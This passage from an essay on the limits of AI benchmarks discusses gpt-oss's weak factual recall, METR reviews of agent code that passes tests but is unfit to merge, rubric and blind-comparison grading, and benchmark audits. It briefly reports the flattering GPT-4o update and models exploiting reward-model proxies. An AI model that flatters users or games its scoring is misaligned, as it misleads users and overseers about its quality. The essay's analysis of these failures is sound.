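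Goedecke explains the pattern by the control developers have over training text they generate. They would be foolish not to include problems like the ones on popular benchmarks. A model trained on broad data gets good at the same benchmarks more or less by accident and learns a great deal else, so the two kinds of model can have equal scores but quite different knowledge. BETR, which ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, also traded other knowledge for benchmark performance, but to a lesser degree and without any synthetic text.

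He also suggests a motive for OpenAI. A company can't recall an open model, and people will try to remove its safeguards. Training on text without harmful content makes the model safer. In his view, OpenAI needed to beat Chinese open models on benchmarks and avoid a scandal, but it had less need for this model to be good at everything because it earns its money from closed models. Another researcher, kalomaze, suspected that OpenAI wanted to avoid copyrighted text, which would lead to similar training data.

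Goedecke works at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but says he has no inside knowledge. He bet that Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the Phi work before joining OpenAI, was part of the effort. The model card, by Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, lists Bubeck among its many authors. This is modest support, since it doesn't show what Bubeck worked on or how much of the text was synthetic.

Safety filtering is a poor explanation for the missing television casts. OpenAI removed harmful material, especially on biological weapons, with filters it had already used for GPT-4o, which was not criticized for lacking knowledge of popular culture. The filters don't seem to have removed much knowledge even of biology. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, to see how far an attacker could get, the model was most capable in biology.

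phil111 suspected that OpenAI had stripped out popular knowledge on purpose to protect ChatGPT from a free competitor, while admitting that this might be paranoia. Nothing in the thread supports the motive. A company that cared mainly about reasoning and didn't much mind losing trivia would produce the same model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* says that training focused on "reasoning, efficiency, and real-world usability", which fits indifference as well as it fits sabotage.

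A combination of size and data seems the most likely explanation. Size explains much of the difference between the two gpt-oss models. Narrow training data would explain why the smaller one does worse than other models of its size and why the missing knowledge seems to fall outside academic subjects. This would not show that benchmarks drove the choice of data, because a company could choose the same data for safety, copyright or cost reasons and get high scores as a by-product.

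### Qwen3 at a fixed size

Two versions of another model help to separate size from training. phil111 has a private test of widely known facts and gave scores for several open models:

| Model | Parameters | Score on phil111's test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 69.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 74.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, first version | 30 billion | 42.3 |
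| Qwen3 30B, "2507" version | 30 billion | 57.1 |

The first Qwen3 30B scored 20 points below a model a tenth of its size. A few months later, the 2507 version, with the same number of parameters, scored nearly 15 points higher than the first. If the test is at all reliable, a model of this size can hold far more popular knowledge than the first version showed, and its developers trained it in a way that left that knowledge out, whether deliberately or not.

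The later version may have learned new facts or become better at recalling ones it had already stored. Calderon and colleagues' method for separating missing knowledge from failed recall could show which happened.

phil111 has a theory about Qwen too. Chinese developers, on this view, don't expect to win many English-speaking users from OpenAI and Google, so they keep broad knowledge in Chinese and cut the English data down to what MMLU and GPQA reward. As evidence, phil111 points to high scores on a Chinese version of SimpleQA and low ones on the English version. That comparison is a good idea, since it holds the model fixed and changes only the audience. It would be better evidence with scores from Western models in both languages alongside.

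phil111 gave no score on this test for gpt-oss-20b, only the remark that Qwen3 30B did "FAR better". The questions are private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents anyone from checking whether they favour American television.

### Leaving facts to search

Several people in the thread thought the complaint was misguided. One compared television casts to the names of professors at a local high school, and said search could supply such things. Another pointed out that nobody can compress the whole world into 16 gigabytes. The commentator Teortaxes, whom thezvi quotes, thought that, judging by their error rates, the models were close to the "very tiny reasoning model with no knowledge" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considers an ideal.

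OpenAI trained both models to use a browsing tool, partly to make them more factual, but ran SimpleQA and PersonQA with browsing switched off. The scores therefore overstate the problem for someone who always has search available. One person who replied to Mowshowitz's post had hoped to run the smaller model at home with no internet connection, and the scores are accurate for that use.

Search helps only if the model uses it when needed. Teortaxes asked whether gpt-oss has enough knowledge to recognize when to look something up, since models tend to be confident when they are wrong. The SimpleQA figures are somewhat worrying because if gpt-oss-120b searched only when it would otherwise decline to answer, it would search on 5% of the questions and get 78% of all questions wrong. A developer can avoid this by training the model to search for every factual question, though this makes answers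 slower.

phil111's other objection is more interesting. A person writing a joke or a metaphor draws on things they already have in mind, often from unrelated fields, and cannot search for a connection that hasn't occurred to them. A model that has to look up popular culture may therefore answer questions about it perfectly well and still write dull stories. This is plausible, and the equations in the poems at least show that something had gone wrong with the writing. It is also very hard to test, because no factual benchmark scores the use of a fact that nobody asked about.

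### A known weakness and an unheeded one

OpenAI had measured the shortage of obscure facts in gpt-oss with SimpleQA, a test it wrote itself, and published the result. But in the model card's main list of evaluations, the group for "reasoning and factuality" consists of AIME, GPQA, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. SimpleQA comes later, among the safety tests. The company knew about the weakness and judged it acceptable, but most people who saw the headline charts didn't see it.

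A new benchmark would have made no difference there, since the low score already existed and did not stop the release. In the two-item model of spillover, this item can be measured but has a very small weight. By contrast, neither MMLU nor SimpleQA covers the popular facts on phil111's list well.

OpenAI already had a test that showed the weakness in gpt-oss, but it had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, and it overrode its testers' doubts. Goedecke adds that OpenAI partly blamed the way it had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are a proxy for quality, and flattery can raise them because people like praise.

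### Languages and laboratory work

The gpt-oss card shows two more gaps that are not visible in its headline scores. The MMLU questions have been professionally translated into 14 languages, so a model can be tested on the same knowledge in each. gpt-oss-120b scored 90.0% on the English original, 85.9% in Spanish, 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba. OpenAI describes its multilingual results as close to o4-mini's. They are close on average, at 81.3% against o4-mini's 85.2%, but gpt-oss-120b trails by 2.1 points in Spanish, 9.0 in Swahili and 8.4 in Yoruba.

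Since the questions are the same, the model must have many of the facts it fails to supply in Yoruba. More training text about law or chemistry would do little for a Yoruba speaker, who needs the model to understand the question and connect it to what it learned in English. An English benchmark can't detect this problem, however difficult its questions are.

In one multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge in laboratory biology, the kind that scientists pick up by doing the work, every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts, which was 63%. OpenAI then built a harder test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, and for each they wrote three questions asking what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts took the test, and every model scored below their 80th percentile, which was 36.4%.

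A reader who saw only the multiple-choice results would have concluded that the models knew more practical biology than most specialists. Part of the reversal may come from the format, because a model can often eliminate wrong options without knowing the right answer. The models also scored below the 80th percentile, which means they may or may not have been better than the average expert. The results date from August 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. But OpenAI found this gap by asking scientists for unpublished knowledge, which is slow and expensive, and few benchmark makers do it.

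### What one model can show

gpt-oss proves that a model can score 90% on MMLU and still get most of SimpleQA wrong. One example is enough to refute the idea that a high score guarantees broad knowledge. It is not enough to show that aiming at benchmarks caused the gap, or that the gap is unusual.

People also noticed gpt-oss because its knowledge was surprisingly poor for a model with such scores, so it isn't a random example. Suppose a hundred models come out in a year, and each one's factual knowledge differs from what its other scores predict by a random, normally distributed amount. The worst of them would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the prediction, and users would complain about it, even if no developer had done anything differently.

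A comparison group would help with this if researchers chose it before looking at the factual scores. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) has part of the right design. It ran both gpt-oss models and six other open models, with 14.7 to 235 billion parameters, on ten benchmarks under the same settings, which removes the differences between hosts that Ihle found. To learn about causes, a study would also need models of similar size whose developers had disclosed their training data. It could then test whether models trained on more benchmark-like text score lower on popular facts than their size and general scores would predict.

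For now, the most informative comparisons are between models in the same family, which share most things, such as the two gpt-oss models or the two versions of Qwen3 30B. Neither pair isolates the effect of aiming at benchmarks, because no company has released two models of the same size, one trained to raise its scores and the other trained without regard to them.

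## Work that is hard to score

A quiz can test whether a model knows the casts of popular comedies, because each question has an agreed answer. Testing whether a model has good editorial judgement or would pick good research projects is much harder, because somebody competent has to judge the work. Several recent studies have collected such judgements and compared them with automated scores.

### Why some knowledge resists scoring

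Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering, at a given angle of lean, along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help anyone ride.

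Tacit knowledge is a problem for training data because people don't write down what they can't put into words. Work that depends on it can still be scored when the result is easy to check. An examiner can check that a cyclist stays upright without anyone explaining how it's done. Scoring becomes difficult when judging the result also takes tacit knowledge. An experienced editor can see that a paragraph is dull but can't supply a rule that a program could use to detect dullness.

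Some work is hard to score for reasons other than tacit knowledge. Ten good letters of condolence may not share a single sentence, so a program that compared a model's letter with a reference letter would mostly measure similarity rather than quality. The value of a research direction may take five years to become clear. By then, nobody will be using the model that proposed it, and luck and funding will also have affected the outcome.

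Sometimes people dispute the scoring criteria. The position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have to deliberate to construct standards for whether a system is safe or aligned with human values, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is asking. Those standards can conflict, and some definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once under reasonable assumptions. A benchmark for such a quality may only measure whichever definition caught on first.

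They worry more about research as a whole than about any one model. They borrow the biological term exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another, and argue that benchmarks put ideas at a disadvantage when nobody can foresee their eventual use. Around 2000, a method called support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on benchmarks, and most of the field moved to it. A few researchers kept working on neural networks, which became the basis of modern AI. If a better way of teaching models judgement exists but does badly on current benchmarks, researchers might abandon it before anyone learns that it is better.

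This is hard to test because every idea in the paper's examples eventually succeeded, so none of them is a permanent loss. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe innovations that never happened, but reply that people protect biodiversity without knowing which species will matter. Benchmarks can also help unfashionable ideas gain acceptance. Neural networks won over the field in 2012 by beating established methods on ImageNet, a result sceptics could not easily dismiss. If the field had judged ideas by reputation, neural networks might have taken longer to succeed.

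### How far checking limits training

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei claimed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He starts from the idea that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. A factual essay is the reverse, because a writer can produce plausible claims faster than anyone can check them.

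Wei considers a task more verifiable the more people agree on what a good solution is, can check a solution quickly, can check many at once, get a result that closely tracks quality, and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He adds that preparation can make a task more verifiable. For example, writing an answer key for a mathematics exam takes effort once, and every later check then takes almost none.

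"Proportional" shouldn't be taken literally, because neither quantity has a unit. The reason a task is hard to verify also matters. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of other judges. A majority vote of seven such judges is right about 97% of the time. If each judge is right only 60% of the time, it takes about 65 of them to reach 95%. Noisy judgement is therefore expensive, but a developer with enough money can still train on it. Adding judges doesn't remove a bias they share. If all 65 slightly prefer longer answers, adding more makes the majority prefer longer answers more consistently.

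In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on checked mathematics improved conversation less than chat training did, which fits a mild version of Wei's claim. But the chat training used a reward model and no answer key, so developers can train for qualities that a program can't check exactly. A model trained this way learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, which may not be what people need.

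### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Software is good for comparing the two kinds of scoring because a program can check some parts of a task but not others. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, made such a comparison in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent didn't see the original programmers' tests, and METR excluded runs in which it had found the human solution online.

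The agent passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found that a project could not merge any of them, meaning accept them into its code, without substantial further work. The table gives the share of solutions with each fault.

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 solutions) | Passed the tests (4 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
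| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was closely related to whether the code worked and hardly related to anything else. If that held in general, selecting agents by their test results would barely improve documentation or readability. But four solutions are far too few to establish that pattern. Even if half of all passing solutions were fit to merge, all four in a sample would be unfit about 6% of the time. METR also advised readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously.

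METR estimated that the solutions that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the maintainer had taken to do the whole task. The agent had done useful work, but the score overstated how much. Both projects are also mature and unusually strict about these faults, most of which wouldn't matter to someone writing a script for private use.

In March 2026, METR published a larger follow-up on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software problems graded by automated tests. This time the reviewers included people who maintain the projects. The group looked at 296 AI-written solutions (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the reviewers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

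Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. A fair comparison measures agents against that rate, so if maintainers approved 34% of a model's solutions, the model would be at half the human rate. METR's figure of about half includes this kind of adjustment.

Maintainers rejected code for reasons that included poor quality, damage to unrelated parts of the program and failures of core function, according to daily.dev's summary of *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. The researchers also found signs that maintainer approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but considered this finding weaker. The agents had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would have, so the researchers did not think they had found a limit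 on what the models could do.

A rejection may not mean that the agent lacked knowledge. An agent that leaves out documentation can usually write it when asked, so it has the skill but doesn't apply it, much like a model that has stored a fact but fails to recall it. An agent that doesn't know a project's unwritten conventions does lack knowledge, and more prompting won't help unless the prompt contains those conventions. Neither study separates the two cases. It would help to separate them if every agent received one round of comments that named no specific fault, and the study counted what each agent then repaired.

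### Progress where nobody can check quickly

A gap at one moment doesn't show that hard-to-score abilities have stopped improving. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

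METR also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than being useful to METR's own staff. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

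Tests before release show a similar pattern. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 could solve some software tasks that no public model it had evaluated had solved, but on an open-ended research task the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) describes that later model as substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

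These findings count against the strong claim that models will not improve at tasks nobody can easily check. Todd (2026) also disputes this claim in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, arguing that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify.

One of his examples is LMCA, a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts score each argument, and a model does well when its scores are close to theirs. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. METR (2026) used the same test to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. Another example is a set of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

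Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. He argues that they still improve because verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods work but take longer, and because training on checkable tasks also helps with other tasks.

Older results from METR are consistent with this. In its 2025 study of time horizons, METR rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as irreversible mistakes and success that is hard to measure. According to emptysqua.re's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, messiness held models back more than people. However, METR saw no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also reports similar exponential trends in fields other than software, starting from very different levels.

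Todd doesn't discuss a limitation of all this evidence, which is that someone has to score a hard-to-score task to show that models are improving at it. LMCA exists because experts rated a thousand arguments, which made the task easier to score. The list of improving abilities therefore leaves out any ability that nobody has scored. Even a model that reached the experts' level on LMCA would have learned only to agree with one group of raters about arguments in a few subjects, which is narrower than sound philosophical judgement.

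### From a score to a result

Records of how people use models cover work whether or not it is easy to score. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI examined how coding agents affected its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents succeeded without human help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%.

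By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, which implies that their horizon in real use more than doubled in seven months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have nearly quadrupled.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such figures with projections from METR's benchmark. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times the one Google reported. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals only about 18 months of progress. Todd's claim that AI is a couple of years behind on messier work would imply a gap at least as large. Naam and Todd disagree about whether the delay is constant. Naam finds that the gap has been growing, and if that continues, real use will not catch up on the schedule Todd expects.

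Some of the gap comes from how people count the hours. METR says its two-hour tasks would take a new employee with little context two hours. Someone who knows a project well can do much more in that time, so a task that takes two hours at OpenAI may be harder than one of METR's two-hour tasks.

Ease of checking alone also does not determine how often agents succeed in use. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. A programmer can test serving code by running it, but someone monitoring a training run has to judge whether an odd reading matters. Based on Wei's claim, we would expect agents to do better at writing serving code, unless the coding tasks were much harder in other ways, which they may well have been.

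A score can also fail to predict results because it leaves out the person using the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

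| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group on either measure, partly because they left out important details when they described the symptoms. The models also often mentioned a relevant condition alongside wrong ones, and people didn't know which to pick.

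The models clearly had the medical knowledge. Whether they had a gap depends on what one expects of them. A good doctor knows that patients leave things out, asks about what is missing and makes sure the patient understands the important point. If a medical assistant should do the same, these models lacked a skill that medical exam questions don't test, because the questions supply all the relevant details. Doctors learn this skill mostly from practice, and it is the sort Polanyi had in mind. Bean, Payne and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor conversations with a language model playing the patient predicted the failures. The three models are now old, and current ones may ask better questions, but only another trial with real people would show how much that helps.

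In programming, much of the productivity gain from AI is lost between writing code and releasing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* If coding rose by the full 180%, releases per unit of coding fell by more than half. Downloads also did not keep pace with coding.

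The study shows that the amount of code, which is easy to count, greatly overstates the benefit. This result doesn't measure what models don't know, because releases also wait for people to review code, agree on plans and talk to customers, and a faster programmer doesn't speed up any of that. More releases also compete for the same users. A developer that trained models to write even more code would gain little in finished software unless it also dealt with whatever else was delaying releases.

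### What expert rubrics add

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking a piece of work. It lets a benchmark accept many different good answers. The best-known example in medicine is OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), on which gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini. 262 doctors, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion belongs to a particular conversation. One might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance, and another might subtract points for recommending a dangerous dose.

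A language model reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The score for a conversation is

score = (points for all the criteria the reply meets) / (total of the positive points available)

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria worth 10, 7 and 3 points and one negative criterion that deducts 6 points for a mistake. A reply that meets the first and third positive criteria but also makes the mistake gets (10 + 3 − 6)/20, or 35%. The benchmark's overall score is the average across conversations.

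Grading with rubrics is a large advance on multiple choice. A rubric can give a model credit for asking about something the user left out, as the models in the medical trial needed to do. It also lets developers see which criteria a model keeps missing. Deliberation among doctors is one way to construct a standard where none exists naturally, so HealthBench partly answers Lotfi and colleagues. HealthBench's grading model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

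The rubric is still a proxy, and a developer could exploit its weaknesses without meaning to. In the example above, a reply that says only "call an ambulance now" scores 50%. A long reply that also covers the 7-point and 3-point items scores 100%, though a frightened person might be better off with the short one. HealthBench has criteria for clear communication, but many more for completeness. A model trained until it satisfies such rubrics will probably give thorough and rather long replies.

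There is a hint of this in the doctors' own scores. When OpenAI asked doctors to write replies without help, their replies scored well below those of the models. Doctors could improve on replies from models of September 2024, but not on replies from models of April 2025. The models may have become better than doctors at answering written questions, or doctors may write briefly while the rubrics reward coverage. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a trial that followed what patients did after reading each kind of reply could.

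HealthBench also grades only one reply to a fixed conversation. A real person reacts to each message, misunderstands some of it and may not come back. The failure in the medical trial happened during such exchanges, so a model could score very well on HealthBench and still leave its users no better at deciding what to do.

### Blind comparison

Experts can write a criterion only for something they can put into words. Asking them which of two pieces of work is better avoids this limit, because they can use tacit knowledge without explaining it. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to judge professional work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their own work, each of which would take a person about seven hours. The products include legal briefs,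 slide decks, engineering drawings and care plans, and an exact-match program could mark hardly any of them.

Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model equal to the professional would score somewhat above 50%. These results show rapid improvement on work that most benchmarks would leave out, and are further evidence against the strong claim about hard-to-score tasks.

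Two experts judging the same pair agreed about 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, and assuming that one of the two products really is better, the share *q* of correct judgements satisfies

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

which gives *q* ≈ 0.82. Each expert would then be right about four times in five, and a panel of seven would seldom be wrong. Where experts disagree because they want different things, there may be no correct judgement to find, and the panel's verdict only shows which taste is more common.

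Paying seven experts for every comparison is expensive, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts about 66% of the time. That seems close to the experts' 71%, but unlike the experts, the grader can be used millions of times during training, which gives a fault that hardly matters in a single evaluation many chances to shape the model. This is how a proxy's score rose while performance on the real goal fell in OpenAI's experiments with reward models.

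Human judges have faults too, such as giving too much weight to presentation. Prompting GPT-5 to check its formatting raised its win rate by about five points. Much of that gain may be deserved, since good formatting is part of professional work. But an expert can see the layout of a slide deck at once, while checking every figure in it might take hours. Training a model on such comparisons would therefore reward tidy charts more than correct ones. Letting judges use the work before comparing it would take longer but catch more errors.

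Blind comparison is also less helpful than a rubric for finding what is missing. A loss shows that the judge preferred the other product, but the judge's written reasons may not identify why. A developer who wants to find gaps would benefit from using both. Blind comparison can detect that something is wrong, and rubrics can record the faults that judges describe. Each new rubric will still omit any faults the judges couldn't describe.

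Neither method tests whether a model can work out what the task should be. GDPval gives the model a complete brief and the necessary files. A lawyer often has to work out what a client needs from a confused account of a dispute, and may conclude that the client shouldn't sue. Experts could judge that advice too, but they would need to know the client's situation, and would often have to wait to see how the dispute turned out.

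## Audits of what benchmarks contain

Most coding benchmarks share GDPval's limitation, because their makers decide in advance what the program should do. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 model releases by six companies between October 2025 and October 2026 and found 26 public coding benchmarks in them. In 24 of these, each task states the required behaviour, and the grading checks whether the model's code achieves it. The other two include questions about existing code or reviews of it. None has publicly documented tasks that require the model to judge whether the required behaviour is a good idea, which programmers often have to decide before writing any code. *SLR-Eval* also introduces a benchmark for designing specifications, so its makers had a reason to look for this gap, but anyone can check their count.

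People can find a gap like this without running a model, by reading the items, or the papers that describe them, and comparing them with what the benchmark's makers say it covers. Several groups have done so, and others have written software to help.

### The benchmarks that companies report

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026), Baack, Buschek and Bohacek collected 231 benchmarks that 11 major AI companies highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. With so many benchmarks available, a company can easily leave out those its model does badly on.

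Desai and colleagues checked which of the 56 benchmarks in their study appeared in 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026, and found that a few recurred often. At least eight releases reported MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Companies that tested for social bias used a set of questions called BBQ, either alone or with one other bias benchmark. Any kind of bias that BBQ omits could therefore go unmeasured in several leading models.

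Outside auditors also concentrate on popular tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took part of its sample from the release reports of five models, keeping only benchmarks that at least two of the reports cited. This directs effort towards influential tests but leaves out benchmarks that only one company reports, for which outsiders have the fewest other results to compare.

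### Reviews of published benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for mentions of benchmarks and language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts then recorded what each benchmark's makers wanted to measure and what they claimed, where the tasks came from, and how the scoring worked.

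| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Some or all items come from an existing benchmark | 42.6% |
| The paper compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

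Of the definitions the papers gave, 47.8% were of constructs whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. Without an agreed definition, nobody can list the topics a benchmark should include, so nobody can count the ones it lacks.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, including some that are very important to current development. Because the experts coded papers, the review shows how carefully people build benchmarks but not which topics the benchmarks omit.

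Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. They ask benchmark makers to define the construct they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks, and acknowledge the limits of any reused data. Benchmark makers should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the errors that models make, and justify the claim that the score measures the construct. The first recommendation would do the most to expose gaps, since it includes stating which aspects of the construct the benchmark leaves out.

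One paper tries out its recommendations on GSM8K and concludes that the benchmark is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. But GSM8K's makers also present it as a way to study informal reasoning, and its problems demand reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic. Whether GSM8K has large gaps therefore depends on what it is claimed to measure, since it covers grade-school word problems fairly well but logical reasoning in general poorly.

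*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission, covers complaints from a wider range of fields. It draws on about 110 papers from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks. The researchers started with one well-known critique, then followed its references and the later papers that cited it. They sorted the complaints into nine overlapping groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, narrow scope, commercial pressure and gaming. Because they selected papers for being critical, the review can't show how common each fault is.

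In 2023, Blagec and colleagues compared existing clinical benchmarks with the tasks that doctors said they wanted AI to help with. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the doctors' needs, and none covered the tasks they requested most urgently. Other fields could copy this design, which used the doctors' requests as a reference list to identify missing tests. Examining the benchmarks alone would have offered no systematic way to notice what they lacked.

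Eriksson and colleagues also describe a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Every collapsed lung in the test may have been real, so checking the items' topics would not have revealed the fault. Researchers had to compare the model's results on different kinds of image.

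### Matching test items to work

Haupt and colleagues modelled how laboratories respond to benchmarks and also audited the items in OLMES, a standard collection that includes MMLU and HellaSwag. They wanted to know whether models that improved on these items would also get better at work that people want AI to do.

Haupt and colleagues based their reference list on a survey in which 1,500 workers rated tasks from their jobs by how much they wanted AI to automate them and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. The researchers grouped the tasks into 24 kinds of mental work, such as scheduling or interpreting information for others. A language model then picked the five kinds most closely related to each test item.

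Most items matched activities such as getting information, analysing data and solving problems. Only 6% of the matches in the analysis based on automation were with activities where workers welcomed both automation and AI assistance. Between 27% and 29% of matches were with valuable activities where workers wanted little or no AI involvement. Mathematics did especially badly, with each of the 52 mathematics items in a sample of 317 ranking below at least one general-knowledge item on both measures of what workers want.

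The matching is loose, since a multiple-choice question about buoyancy is only distantly related to anyone's job. Workers' wishes are also an imperfect guide to which knowledge matters, because a doctor may not want AI to make diagnoses but still want it to know which drugs interact. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out consumers, students and scientists. The audit is better evidence that nobody chose these items with workers in mind than that the items are worthless.

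The study's cost estimates bear more directly on missing knowledge. Using a family of small models with known training histories, the study estimated the cheapest way to improve each item. This was fine-tuning on examples for 50% of the items, reinforcement learning for 35% and more pretraining for 14%. The items that needed pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those that needed fine-tuning. A developer who wants to raise a plain average would therefore work on the items that respond to fine-tuning. It is plausible that the expensive items are the ones that require new facts, though the study did not test this. If they are, weighting all items equally would discourage developers from adding knowledge. The models had only 4 billion parameters, so the ratio may be different for leading models.

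### Uneven mixtures of subjects

A benchmark can include a subject and still give it too few items to affect the score. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models and found that biology dominates ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Geography, physics, chemistry and environmental science make up much less of it.

Suppose 70% of a science test is biology and three other subjects make up 10% each. A model that gets 90% of the biology questions and half of the other questions right scores 78%. If all four subjects had equal weight, it would score 60%.

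Their measure, called Harmony, gives each group of items a share *p* that depends on its size and shrinks if the model's accuracy on the group is far from its overall accuracy. For *k* groups,

Harmony = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k) / log k

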